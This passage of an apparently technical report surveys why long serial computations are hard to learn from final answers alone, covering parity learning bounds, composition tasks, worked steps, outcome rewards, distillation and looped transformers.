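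No single horizon describes all tasks well. Among tasks whose horizons could be estimated separately, Astra's ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on detecting sabotage from an agent's actions. Human time is also a poor measure of serial depth, since a person may take minutes on a calculation that a network can do mostly in parallel. Filler still helped Astra in some areas. For example, 500 filler numbers raised its competition mathematics score by 12 percentage points.

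### Multi-hop recall and the use of added layers

Astra's perfect score on N-hop lookup included chains of ten lookups. This is compatible with the theory, because ten lookups need at most about ten layers when done one at a time, or four rounds with pointer doubling. Chains much longer than the number of layers would test the limit better.

Multi-hop recall is a related task that uses facts learned in training. To name the birthplace of a novel's author in one pass, a model has to recall the author and then the birthplace. Each layer normally has its own weights, so the birthplace has to be available in a layer after the one that identifies the author. If the model can retrieve the birthplace only in earlier layers, it may be able to name the novel's author and, when given the author's name, the birthplace, but fail to combine the two steps. Writing the author's name avoids this problem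 because the name then goes through every layer again. Reusing the same layers within a pass could also make the birthplace available later.

More layers make longer chains of dependent steps possible, but a model may use them for something else, such as refining an answer that earlier layers already found. The humanoid experiment suggests that added depth can be useful, though it involved small control networks rather than language models. Astra's improvement on chained lookups could come from more layers, better use of the same number, or a parallel shortcut. Researchers could help separate these explanations by training otherwise similar language models with different numbers of layers and measuring the longest chain each can follow in one pass.

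## Why long computations are hard to learn from answers alone

Training can fail to teach a network a computation for three reasons. There may be no setting of the weights that performs the computation, several computations may fit the data equally well, or the training method may not find the right weights in a reasonable time. The limits on circuits of fixed depth concern only whether suitable weights exist. For many long computations such weights exist, and a modest amount of data is enough to identify them. But gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, often can't find them when the training data contains only inputs and final answers.

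### A hidden set of ten bits

The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the answer is whether a hidden set of 10 of them contains an odd number of ones. The learner must work out from examples which 10 bits matter.

A very small network can represent this function. The answer depends only on how many of the 10 bits are ones, which is a number from 0 to 10. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains that a network with one hidden layer of 11 ReLU neurons can match any pattern of answers to those 11 numbers. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

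Finding the set also takes little data. Each example gives one equation in arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. The equation has 50 unknowns, each representing whether a particular bit is in the set. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the set from slightly more than 50 examples.

Gradient descent needs far more, because partial progress doesn't improve the predictions. Suppose a network has found nine of the right bits and has one wrong. Its answer is correct only when the missing bit and the wrong bit are equal, which happens half the time. A network with all 10 bits wrong is also correct half the time. Both have the same loss, so the loss can't be used to tell which is closer to the right choice among the roughly 10.3 billion ways to choose 10 bits from 50.

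### How little a gradient reveals

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem. Take a collection H of possible target functions that are uncorrelated with each other, as different parities are. For a network with any fixed weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most

G²/|H|

|H| is the number of functions in the collection, and G² is a bound on the average squared gradient of the network's output for one example.

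The target affects the gradient for each weight only through its correlation with the output's derivative with respect to that weight. No function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once, because its squared correlations with them can't add up to more than its own mean square. If there are |H| possible targets, all uncorrelated with each other, the derivative's squared correlation with a target is therefore on average at most 1/|H| of the derivative's mean square.

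For the hidden set of 10 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has an average squared size of at most about G²/10¹⁰. Estimating the gradient from n examples adds random error with an average squared size of up to about G²/n. The learner would need on the order of 10 billion examples to distinguish the target-dependent part from the error, compared with about 50 for Gaussian elimination. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem.

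Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to compute the parity of a randomly chosen set of input bits. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. A 30-bit input has about 1.1 billion possible sets of bits.

Small hidden sets are much easier to learn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that ordinary two-layer networks can learn a parity of k bits out of d from roughly d^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 2,500 examples for 3 bits out of 50, and each additional bit multiplies the number by 50.

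### Statistical queries

A nearly uninformative gradient doesn't prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct a parity from the exact gradients on a list of random inputs. A proof of failure therefore has to assume a limit on how precisely the learner can measure the data.

In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner can ask for the average of any function of the input and the answer, but it never sees individual examples. Each average it receives is correct to within a tolerance τ. A gradient is an average of this kind, and an estimate from n examples has a tolerance of roughly 1/√n. Gaussian elimination doesn't fit the model because it combines individual examples exactly.

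Suppose τ is 0.01, about the precision that 10,000 examples give, and scale each query so that its average square is 1. The squared correlations then add up to at most 1, so a query can have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 parities. Zero is an acceptable response for all the others, so one query rules out at most 10,000 of the 10.3 billion candidates. The learner needs at least a million queries, and probably many more, since a network's gradients aren't designed to divide up the candidates efficiently. If the hidden set can have any size, the number of candidates doubles with every additional input bit, so the work grows exponentially.

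Shoshani and Shamir describe two weaknesses in such bounds. The bounds allow the errors in the responses to be as unhelpful as possible, while errors in real training are mostly random. They also show only that every learner has some parity it can't learn. They can't show that a particular parity is hard, because one could design a learner that always outputs it.

### One fixed parity

Standard networks also fail to learn the full parity, whether the whole input contains an odd number of ones, once the input is moderately long. The number of candidate sets can't explain this difficulty, because the full parity depends on every bit and there is no hidden set to find.

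Shoshani and Shamir proved that this failure occurs in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a small random change added at each step. For a parity of s bits, the loss almost certainly stays within e^(−s/18) of a useless network's loss unless the number of steps grows exponentially with s.

The proof measures the correlation between a neuron's on-off state and the parity. For random Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−s/4), which is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for s = 100 bits. The gradient therefore gives so little guidance that the weights mostly drift with the random changes.

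The constants in the theorem are loose. If the starting weights and random changes have standard deviation 1, training runs for a million steps, and the network is just wide enough to represent the answer, the theorem covers only parities of more than about 2,200 bits. It explains why difficulty grows so fast with length but doesn't predict the length at which training fails.

Abbe and colleagues found that a different choice of starting weights makes the full parity learnable. If every weight in the hidden layer starts at exactly +1 or −1, a two-layer network can learn the function in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the input length. If the bits are also written as +1 and −1, each product of a weight and a bit is +1 or −1. Each hidden neuron adds these products, and the total determines how many of them are −1. Whether that number is odd or even gives the parity, except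 that the weights may swap odd and even in the same way for every input. The hidden layer therefore computes most of what the parity requires before training begins.

This advantage depends on the starting weights. For an input of d bits, the proof still works if random variation of about 1/d is added to them, but a large enough constant amount of variation, which does not shrink as d grows, prevents learning. How hard a single function is to learn therefore depends on the network and its starting weights as well as on the function. Shoshani and Shamir note that a sufficiently contrived network can learn any parity by gradient descent, because its starting weights make it carry out Gaussian elimination.

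### Composing hidden steps

Parity can be computed one bit at a time, but it doesn't need a deep network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a task with distinct stages. They gave a network k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to determine whether the number of downward lines was odd. Trained only on final answers, the network succeeded when k was 1 or 2 but made no progress when k was 3, even after 20,000 training steps. When the training data also included the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough. The network could learn each part of the task separately, but with three images the gradient from the final answer contained almost no usable information about how to read a line.

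Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, analysed a task that does seem to need more layers as it gets longer. It uses N items and 2k tables, each of which sends every item to a different item. The prompt lists k of the tables, called σ₁ to σ_k. The other k, called π₁ to π_k, are the same in every example but are never shown, so the model has to learn them. Starting from an item x, the model has to find

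σ_k(π_k(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …))

This combines facts in the prompt with facts the model has learned. For example, a prompt might be "John plays quarterback. The football game is on Sunday. What day does John play?" To answer, the model has to use the learned fact that quarterback is a football position.

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the task, so 16 pairs of tables need only five layers. The first layer combines each hidden table with the table that follows it, and each later layer doubles the number of pairs combined, a technique called pointer doubling. About kN log N examples contain enough information to determine the hidden tables.

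Wang and colleagues nevertheless proved that a statistical-query learner that sees only full-length problems needs a number of queries or examples that grows exponentially with k. A model that has learned every hidden table except one can't answer better than chance, because the missing table could send the current item anywhere. Learning the first tables therefore doesn't improve the model's accuracy until it has learned the rest.

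The exponential requirement disappears if the training data also include shorter problems. In one version of the proof, the model trains first on problems with one pair of tables, then two, four and so on. The first layer learns the hidden tables from the one-pair problems, and at each later stage one more layer learns to combine two results from the layer before. Each stage needs about k⁴N⁶ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling k multiplies this number by 16, whereas it would roughly square an exponential requirement.

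The layers still learn one after another even when problems of all lengths are mixed together, because the later layers receive almost no gradient until the earlier ones have learned their part. This guarantee applies to a simplified transformer with some weights fixed in advance to suit the task. But the group also trained a standard transformer on problems with four pairs of tables. It learned the task from 100,000 examples with one, two or four pairs, and failed when every example had four.

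### When a shallow network gets part of the way

These results suggest that gradient descent can learn a long computation if a simpler one already gives some correct answers. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) tested a version of this idea in which the simpler computation is a shallower network.

They used fractals such as the Cantor set. To make it, you remove the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. The network has to decide whether a point lies in what remains. A deep network can do this efficiently by folding the two halves of the pattern onto each other and reusing the same calculation at every scale, but a shallow network needs exponentially many neurons to classify every point correctly.

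The accuracy the shallow network can reach depends on how the examples are distributed. Suppose half the examples lie in the set and the rest are spread evenly over the gaps from five rounds. Recognising only the largest gap then gives 60% accuracy, and each further round adds 10 points. If all the outside points are instead in the smallest gaps, accuracy stays at 50% until the network recognises those gaps.

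Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that if all the points outside the set lie in small enough gaps, the average gradient at the start of training is almost certainly zero, even for a network deep enough to represent the set. Each neuron bends the network's output at certain points, but the random starting weights are unlikely to put a bend inside the tiny intervals that contain the examples. Without a bend, the output is a straight line across each interval, which can't separate the points in the set from those in the gaps.

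For a network with five layers of 100 neurons, the theorem guarantees this with 99% probability only after about 43 rounds. The smallest gaps are then about 3 × 10⁻²¹ wide, too narrow for standard 64-bit arithmetic to resolve near 1. The experiments are more realistic. In one, a five-layer network trained on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional Cantor pattern with five rounds had almost no errors when the outside points were spread evenly, but did much worse when they were concentrated in the smallest gaps. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, concentrating the points this way made no difference if the network was wide enough.

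Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient descent fails on any function that shallow networks can't approximate better than chance. But gradient descent can also fail on functions that shallow networks approximate well. For example, a network with one hidden layer can represent 10-bit parity perfectly and still not learn it. Learning seems to depend on whether each part of the solution improves the predictions by itself. A good shallow approximation often makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it.

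### Composition in language models

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to answer questions that chain two, three or four facts, without writing anything first. The models could learn all three lengths, but as the number of facts increased, the training data they needed grew exponentially and the number of layers they needed grew proportionally. Pointer doubling would need fewer layers, but a model that recalls facts from its weights probably has to look them up one at a time. Training on easier questions first reduced the data needed but didn't eliminate the problem.

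A model can fail even when its training data show the whole solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a star-shaped network, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The prompt lists the links between points and names the end of one path, and the model has to write the path from the centre to that end. It could do this by tracing the links back from the end and reversing the result.

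During training, the model sees the correct earlier points when it predicts the next one. It quickly learns to continue any path by copying the only onward link, which works for every point except the first. Choosing the first point requires tracing the whole path backwards, and once the model has learned this shortcut, the later points no longer help it learn to do that. In tests the model picks a path at random, so with five paths it is right about a fifth of the time, even when the network of points is very small.

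Noroozizadeh and colleagues then found that models can succeed if they memorise one large network instead of reading a new one in each prompt. They trained a transformer on the individual links and on the first points of 75% of the paths, but no example showed how to combine the links. The transformer chose the first point with up to 100% accuracy on paths it hadn't been trained to find. The networks had up to 50,000 points and paths of 6 to 10 links.

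The model could do this because it had learned similar embeddings, or lists of numbers, for points on the same path. It could find the start of a path in a single step by comparing the end with each point next to the centre, instead of making up to 10 lookups. These embeddings formed even when the group trained the model only on individual links, and models failed to learn to combine the links when the group kept the embeddings fixed. Large networks also required training on each link in both directions. Memorising separate facts can therefore create the structure needed for a long computation, at least on artificial tasks. Results are mixed for questions in ordinary language, even those that involve only two facts.

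Frontier models can plan further ahead, but their planning depth is still limited. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested whether models could plan a route through a graph within a single forward pass. GPT-5.4, given a few examples in its prompt, managed at most seven steps. Larger models handled more branches at each junction better, but their planning depth improved much less. The paper attributes the limit mainly to the difficulty of discovering a planning method when training rewards only success. GPT-5.4's score fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because outsiders don't know what training it had on such tasks. GPT-6 Astra later followed ten lookups without written reasoning, so seven steps isn't a general limit on chained computation. However, following a given chain is easier than planning, which requires choosing among branches.

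### Whether natural tasks are like parity

Parity may be a misleading example, because partial solutions to natural tasks earn credit. Someone who misreads one price while adding up a list still gets close to the right total. Internet text also mixes easy problems with hard ones, much as the experiment by Wang and colleagues mixed different lengths.

Parity itself becomes easier to learn when the bits are less uniform. Suppose each bit is zero 75% of the time instead of 50%. A model that uses nine of the ten hidden bits and ignores the last is then right 75% of the time, because the missing bit is usually zero. The correlation between the model's answer and the right one starts at about 0.001 and doubles with each hidden bit the model finds. Because the initial correlation is so small, detecting which bits matter still takes on the order of a million examples, but that is about a ten-thousandth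 of the earlier estimate for uniform bits.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes this difference between tasks with a measure called the globality degree, which is roughly the number of input tokens a model has to consider together to get any useful information about the answer. Transformers trained from scratch have trouble when this number is high. A task with many steps can have a low globality degree if small parts of the input help to predict the answer.

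But partial structure doesn't always lead to a full solution. A model trained on the fractals could learn the large gaps and never learn the small ones. In the star-shaped network, the easy points made the problem worse by giving the model a shortcut that used up the training signal. The objection is a good reason not to apply the exponential bounds to natural tasks in general, but it doesn't show that training on answers will teach a model every step of a natural task.

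### What this implies for large pretrained models

The gradient bound applies to pretrained models too, because it holds for any weights chosen before the target. If someone picks a random set of 10 bits after a model is pretrained, training the model further on the answers gives it almost no information about the set, however large it is. But the bound doesn't limit what the model can do at test time. Given about 60 examples in its prompt, the model could find the set by writing out Gaussian elimination or running a program that does it.

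The theorems about the full parity are narrower because they apply only to networks with random starting weights and a single hidden layer. A pretrained model starts with many skills that it may be able to combine. For example, if it can already compute the parity of each of the ten consecutive groups of five bits, and the hidden set consists of two of those groups, it has only 45 combinations to consider instead of 10 billion. A task that is very hard for an untrained network may therefore need little further training in a model that can already compute the main parts.

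Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention a proof that extends the full-parity result to composing steps given in a prompt, but leave open whether it can be extended to facts stored in the weights. None of these theorems measures how much partial structure there is in the tasks that matter to AI developers, so they can't be used to predict how much training compute a frontier model will need for a longer task.

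In the worst case, training compute can grow much faster than test-time compute as a problem gets longer. Suppose a network must learn, from answers alone, to compute the parity of a hidden subset of 50 input bits in a single pass. Each bit added to the subset multiplies the number of training examples it needs by about 50. A model that already knows which bits to use and can write down a running total needs only about one more token for each added bit.

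## Learning long computations from worked steps, easier cases and rewards

A learner that sees only final answers gets no credit for partial progress towards the hidden set of 10 bits among 50. Intermediate supervision gives that credit by including the correct steps in the training data along with the answers. Suppose each example shows the parities of five pairs of hidden bits, then the results of combining those parities two at a time until only the answer is left. The learner has to choose among 1,225 pairs of bits to explain the first result. Later steps can also use earlier results, so the number of possible pairs grows to 1,653 by the last step. Because the learner can settle each step separately, it considers about 13,000 candidate pairs over all nine steps instead of 10.3 billion sets of 10 bits.

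Worked steps can save examples, computation or both, and here they mostly save computation. The right pair matches the shown result in every example, while a wrong pair matches it half the time. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is about 1%. Reaching the same confidence from answers alone takes about 40 examples. The steps halve the number of examples needed, but they cut the number of candidates by a factor of 800,000.

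### What gradient descent can learn from worked steps

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that neural networks can achieve the computational saving. It studied the parity of a hidden half of d input bits, with intermediate results arranged as above, using a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. The number of training updates the network needs grows only polynomially with d when it is trained with the intermediate results. Without them, its error almost always stays near 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

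The proof relies on teacher forcing, in which the network sees the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. After training, it must use its own steps, so mistakes can spread. But the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of 50 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 5% of the time.

The group extended the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Any such function has a circuit of simple logic gates, and the training data can show the output of each gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time method to learn from answers alone. This is a stronger separation between learning from worked steps and learning from answers than parity gives, because Gaussian elimination can learn parity quickly from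 answers.

In experiments, a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, easily learned the 32-bit version of the parity task when trained on worked steps. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates. Wies and colleagues also cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers, in which accuracy was over 99% after training on worked steps and about 35% without them. They leave open whether a small, fixed number of steps would help as much as the roughly d steps in their proof.

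*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) found that a one-layer transformer can learn such a parity in a single large update. At the start, the model gives equal weight to every position. Suppose the bits are written as +1 and −1, and a step's correct result is multiplied by two earlier values. The product is 1 in every example if the result is computed from those two values. Otherwise, its average over n examples is roughly 1/√n in size. Once n is somewhat larger than d², where d is the number of bits, the gradient clearly points to the right positions. For 50 bits, that means somewhat more than 2,500 examples, ignoring constants.

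A fixed part of this model already computed the parity of any two values, so the model only had to learn which values to combine.

Kim and Suzuki also analysed training without teacher forcing, where the model builds on its own earlier results. Those results are meaningless at first, so errors spread and obscure the useful part of the gradient. They therefore added a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones give informative results. The model then learns one level of the calculation per update, so 32 hidden bits take five updates. The training data still include the correct result of every step.

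Experiments tested these methods on 64-bit inputs with 32 hidden bits. A model trained on answers alone made no progress. A model trained on the steps without teacher forcing or the filter learned some early steps but never predicted the final parity better than chance. With either teacher forcing or the filter, the model solved the task.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a still more general theorem. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate that function. A linear predictor is enough because each written step needs only a simple calculation. *Position* (2025), an essay on the theory of deep learning, derives the result from the fact that efficiently computable functions can be broken down into parts that each depend on few inputs.

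Malach's theorem goes further than the earlier results on what transformers can compute with a chain of thought, which showed only that suitable weights exist. But it assumes that somebody can write the dataset, which requires knowing how to do the calculation. It also treats each step as a separate function with its own parameters, whereas a language model uses the same parameters at every step.

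### How many examples the steps save

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) analyses the more realistic case in which one unknown rule produces every token. The rule runs for T steps, and the last token is the answer. If the training examples show the whole chain, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on T. If they show only the answer, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T or grow at almost any rate in between, but it never grows faster than T.

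Suppose the rule outputs a hidden string of bits, starting from where the prompt leaves off. If the learner sees only the answer after 1,000 steps, each example reveals one bit of the string, and 1,000 different prompts can reveal 1,000 unrelated bits. The learner then needs on the order of 1,000 examples, whereas a single worked example can show all those bits.

These results require the set of possible rules to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the rules in the set can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no outputs. These results also concern only the number of examples needed, not the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. A chain ten times longer needs at most about ten times as many examples, so answers alone contain enough information to learn long chains, and the exponential difficulty is in the computation needed to extract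 it.

The savings also depend on how much the steps reveal. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by asking how easily a learner can tell a wrong candidate from the right one. For any candidate, let q be the probability that it produces both the same steps and the same answer as the right one on a random input. The information from each worked example is −log q. Taking the smallest value of this among all candidates whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time gives a quantity I, and the number of examples needed is about

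(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I

|H| is the number of candidates, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With answers alone, ε takes the place of I. Suppose the candidate that is hardest to rule out gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs but takes different steps on half of them. Then I is 0.69 instead of 0.01, and a worked example is worth 69 ordinary ones. With parity, any wrong set already gives a wrong answer half the time, so the steps have little information to add.

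In simulations with small finite-state machines reading ten symbols, showing the learner the sequence of states reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, close to the predicted 600. Most of the information came from the earlier part of the sequence. In a second test, where a simple rule generated 16 bits in sequence, the reduction was only about fivefold. In both tests the learner compared every candidate with the data, which is practical only for tiny problems, so the results do not measure any reduction in computation.

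Worked steps never increase the number of examples needed if some candidate can reproduce them, but they can do harm if none can. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some candidate matches all the answers but no candidate matches any of the steps. Every candidate then fits the steps equally badly, so a learner that tries to match them learns nothing, while one that uses only the answers succeeds.

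### When rewards for final answers are enough

Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs no worked steps, because the model writes its own. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies when this leads to correct steps. In the paper's simplified setting, the model writes a chain of S steps, and at each step it picks one of several operations it can already perform. Training changes only how often it picks each operation.

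What matters is the task-advantage ratio of an operation at a particular step:

chance of a correct answer if the model picks the operation ÷ chance of a correct answer if it picks another

If the answer is right 30% of the time when the model picks an operation and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio of the two rates, ρ, is 1.5. The expected update to the operation's score is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ. Training therefore raises the scores of operations with a ratio above 1 and lowers the scores of those with a ratio below 1, whether or not the operations are correct.

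Suppose the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some constant α > 0, all the others have ratios below 1, and this stays true as the model improves. Training then converges on the correct chain in a number of iterations that grows as (1 + 1/α)S², ignoring a logarithmic factor. Doubling the length of the chain quadruples the number of iterations. Each attempt is also twice as long, so the number of tokens grows eightfold if the number of attempts per iteration stays the same.

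This count includes only successful attempts. The analysis assumes that the model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, and the failed attempts can take far more compute than the successful ones. If a problem has ten steps with five choices at each, and every step has to be right, a model that picks at random succeeds on average once in 5¹⁰ attempts, or about ten million. The whole R1-Zero training run had about 5.3 million attempts. A success would be very informative, since only the correct steps can produce it, but the model would probably not succeed even once in that many attempts.

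Partial credit changes this. If each wrong step halves the chance of a correct answer instead of ruling it out, random choices succeed about once in 165 attempts. At every step, the correct operation then makes a correct answer twice as likely as a wrong operation does (a ratio of 2), however long the chain is, so the quadratic result applies.

Even so, random choices would almost never succeed on a chain of 100 steps. In practice, therefore, rewards can teach long chains only if the starting model is already good at the individual steps.

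Learning parity from rewards fails for a different reason. Suppose the model goes through 50 bits and decides at random whether to include each one. About half its attempts earn a reward by chance, so rewards are common but provide almost no information. Barzilai and colleagues calculate that α is 1/2⁴⁹ in this case, so training takes an enormous number of iterations.

They doubt that language models often face anything like this, because a mistake in ordinary reasoning usually lowers the chance of a correct answer, and models can often recover from one. This is plausible for mathematics problems, but they didn't measure the ratio in a real language model. They also assume the model has every operation from the start, so their analysis can't show how a model acquires one it lacks.

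### How rewards can teach the wrong steps

A model can also earn regular rewards and still learn the wrong steps. Barzilai's group constructed an example in which the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1, and it rejects everything else. The best policy is to write 1, 1 for either prompt.

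Let p be the model's initial probability of writing 1 at each step. If the first digit is 1, the attempt succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If the first digit is 2, the attempt succeeds only when the second is also 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The task-advantage ratio for writing 1 is the first probability divided by the second, or 2p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only if p is more than a third.

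A model that starts with p at 25% succeeds 25% of the time after writing 1 and 37.5% of the time after writing 2. Training therefore makes 1 rarer, which further lowers the success rate after writing 1. With large batches, this model ends up always writing 2, 2 and succeeding half the time, while a model that starts at 40% ends up succeeding every time. Only the starting point explains the difference, since both models can represent the correct policy and receive accurate rewards.

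More training wouldn't help the first model, because it eventually stops trying the better steps. A few worked examples before reinforcement learning could raise p above a third, and so could a stricter verifier that rejects 2, 2.

### Building long computations from short ones

If a model almost never solves the full problem, the developer can start with shorter ones. This approach let a transformer learn to compose hidden tables. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang et al., 2026) analyses how a learner can create such a curriculum itself. The task is to track a state that changes at each of T steps according to the current input and a fixed, unknown rule. Any stretch of a long problem is therefore a complete short problem, and a model that handles short stretches can solve the long problem by starting each stretch from the previous result.

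Errors add up when the learner joins stretches. To solve a problem made of 100 stretches with at most a 25% chance of failure, it needs an error rate of at most 0.25% on each. Meeting that target with ordinary training would take so many examples that using shorter problems would save nothing. Rajaraman and colleagues instead use boosting, which trains several models in turn, each with more weight on the examples the earlier ones got wrong, and then combines their answers by vote.

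In one version, the learner can ask for the correct state at any step, and each request counts as one label. Labelling all T steps requires a number of labels proportional to T. With stretches of length τ, boosting requires a number roughly proportional to τ + T/τ, which is smallest when τ is √T. For a million steps, this reduces the count from a million to about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Repeatedly subdividing the stretches slows the growth further, until the number of labels grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

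In the version with rewards, the learner starts with a model that can solve short blocks of steps and a verifier that checks guesses. Even if the model solves half of all 10-step blocks, it will almost never solve a 1,000-step problem, so rewarding only full solutions would be useless. If the learner instead masters blocks and joins them, the number of verifier calls it needs grows only roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

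The verifier in this analysis can check the state after any number of steps, which makes it more powerful than the usual kind, such as a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem. The theory also assumes a deterministic rule and a state that contains everything relevant from the past. A long proof or software project often doesn't divide into stretches that someone can pose and check separately. When a task does divide this way, a developer doesn't have to wait for a lucky success on the full problem.

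### Learning from a stronger model's steps

In distillation, a stronger model writes the worked steps instead of a person, and a smaller model trains to predict them. The smaller model gets guidance at every token, as in the theorems on worked steps, so it can learn without first solving any problems itself.

In its report on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training two copies of the same open model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It trained the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, most of them reasoning with verified answers.

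| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The theory of rewards suggests that distillation worked better because it gave the smaller model steps that it could follow but would rarely have found by trial and error. The smaller model started with a lower chance of finding good steps than the much larger model from which DeepSeek made R1. The result may not hold for every student, since a model too small to follow the teacher's steps would face the problem that Altabaa's group warns about.

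The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1. A developer with no stronger model to copy has to do that training itself. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Removing the written steps

A model that has learned to write its steps still has to generate them each time it answers. Further training can sometimes move the calculation into the forward pass, much as AlphaZero's network learned to predict the results of its own searches. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model on full worked solutions. They deleted a few tokens from the start of the working, trained the model to continue without them, and repeated this until only the answer was left.

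At each stage, the model has to learn to do only a small part of the calculation without writing it out, and the remaining written steps still guide its training. With this method, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written working. Training the same model only on answers failed beyond four digits. The network was therefore large enough to do the calculation, but it needed guidance during training to learn how.

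Removing the steps increases training compute to reduce test-time compute. Suppose a developer trains a model of Chinchilla's size on another billion tokens so that it can solve each problem with 1,000 fewer tokens of working. The training takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and saves 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per problem, so it reduces total compute if the model solves more than about 3 million problems.

The model also loses the serial depth that the written steps provided. This matters less for multiplication, because circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. A long calculation that no fixed-depth circuit can do won't fit into a single pass, however gradually the developer removes the steps. The 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B answered just over half of the GSM8K word problems correctly without written steps and about two thirds with them.

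Once the model answers in a single pass, it also cannot spend longer on a harder problem. People and verifiers can no longer check its steps, so a developer who later wants to reward good steps or find the source of a mistake has only the answer to examine.

### What each method needs

Each method supplies guidance that final answers alone don't give, but the guidance has to come from somewhere.

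| Method | Where the guidance comes from | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worked steps | People or programs that can already do the calculation | Nobody knows the steps, or the model can't reproduce them |
| Easier cases | Short problems whose solutions combine into longer ones | The task doesn't divide into parts that someone can check |
| Rewards for answers | A verifier and a good starting model | Successes are too rare, or wrong steps earn them too often |
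| Distillation | A stronger teacher | No stronger model exists, or the student can't follow it |
| Removing written steps | A model that can already write the steps | The calculation needs more serial depth than one pass has |

Developers combine these resources. People's worked solutions in the pretraining text help produce a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Training on the successes that a verifier identifies makes the model stronger, and it can then teach smaller models. The training compute of a distilled model should therefore include a share of its teacher's. That share can be small if many students learn from the same teacher, but the first model to learn a skill must be counted at its full training compute.

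## Models that reuse their layers

The number of layers in a model limits how many sequential steps it can do in a single pass. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, gains depth by running some of its layers repeatedly, feeding their output back in as input. Each extra loop adds sequential steps and computation for every token, but no parameters.

Most recent designs have three parts. A few layers, called the prelude, turn the input into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers for each token. A block of layers then updates this state r times. Before each update, the model combines the state with the prelude's output, so the input is still available after many updates. A few final layers, called the coda, turn the last state into a probability for every next token.

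*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two prelude layers, a four-layer block that repeats, and two coda layers. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, although the model stores only eight. A fixed number of loops still gives a fixed depth, so the theoretical limits on a single pass apply unless the number of loops grows with the size of the problem.

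### What a loop costs

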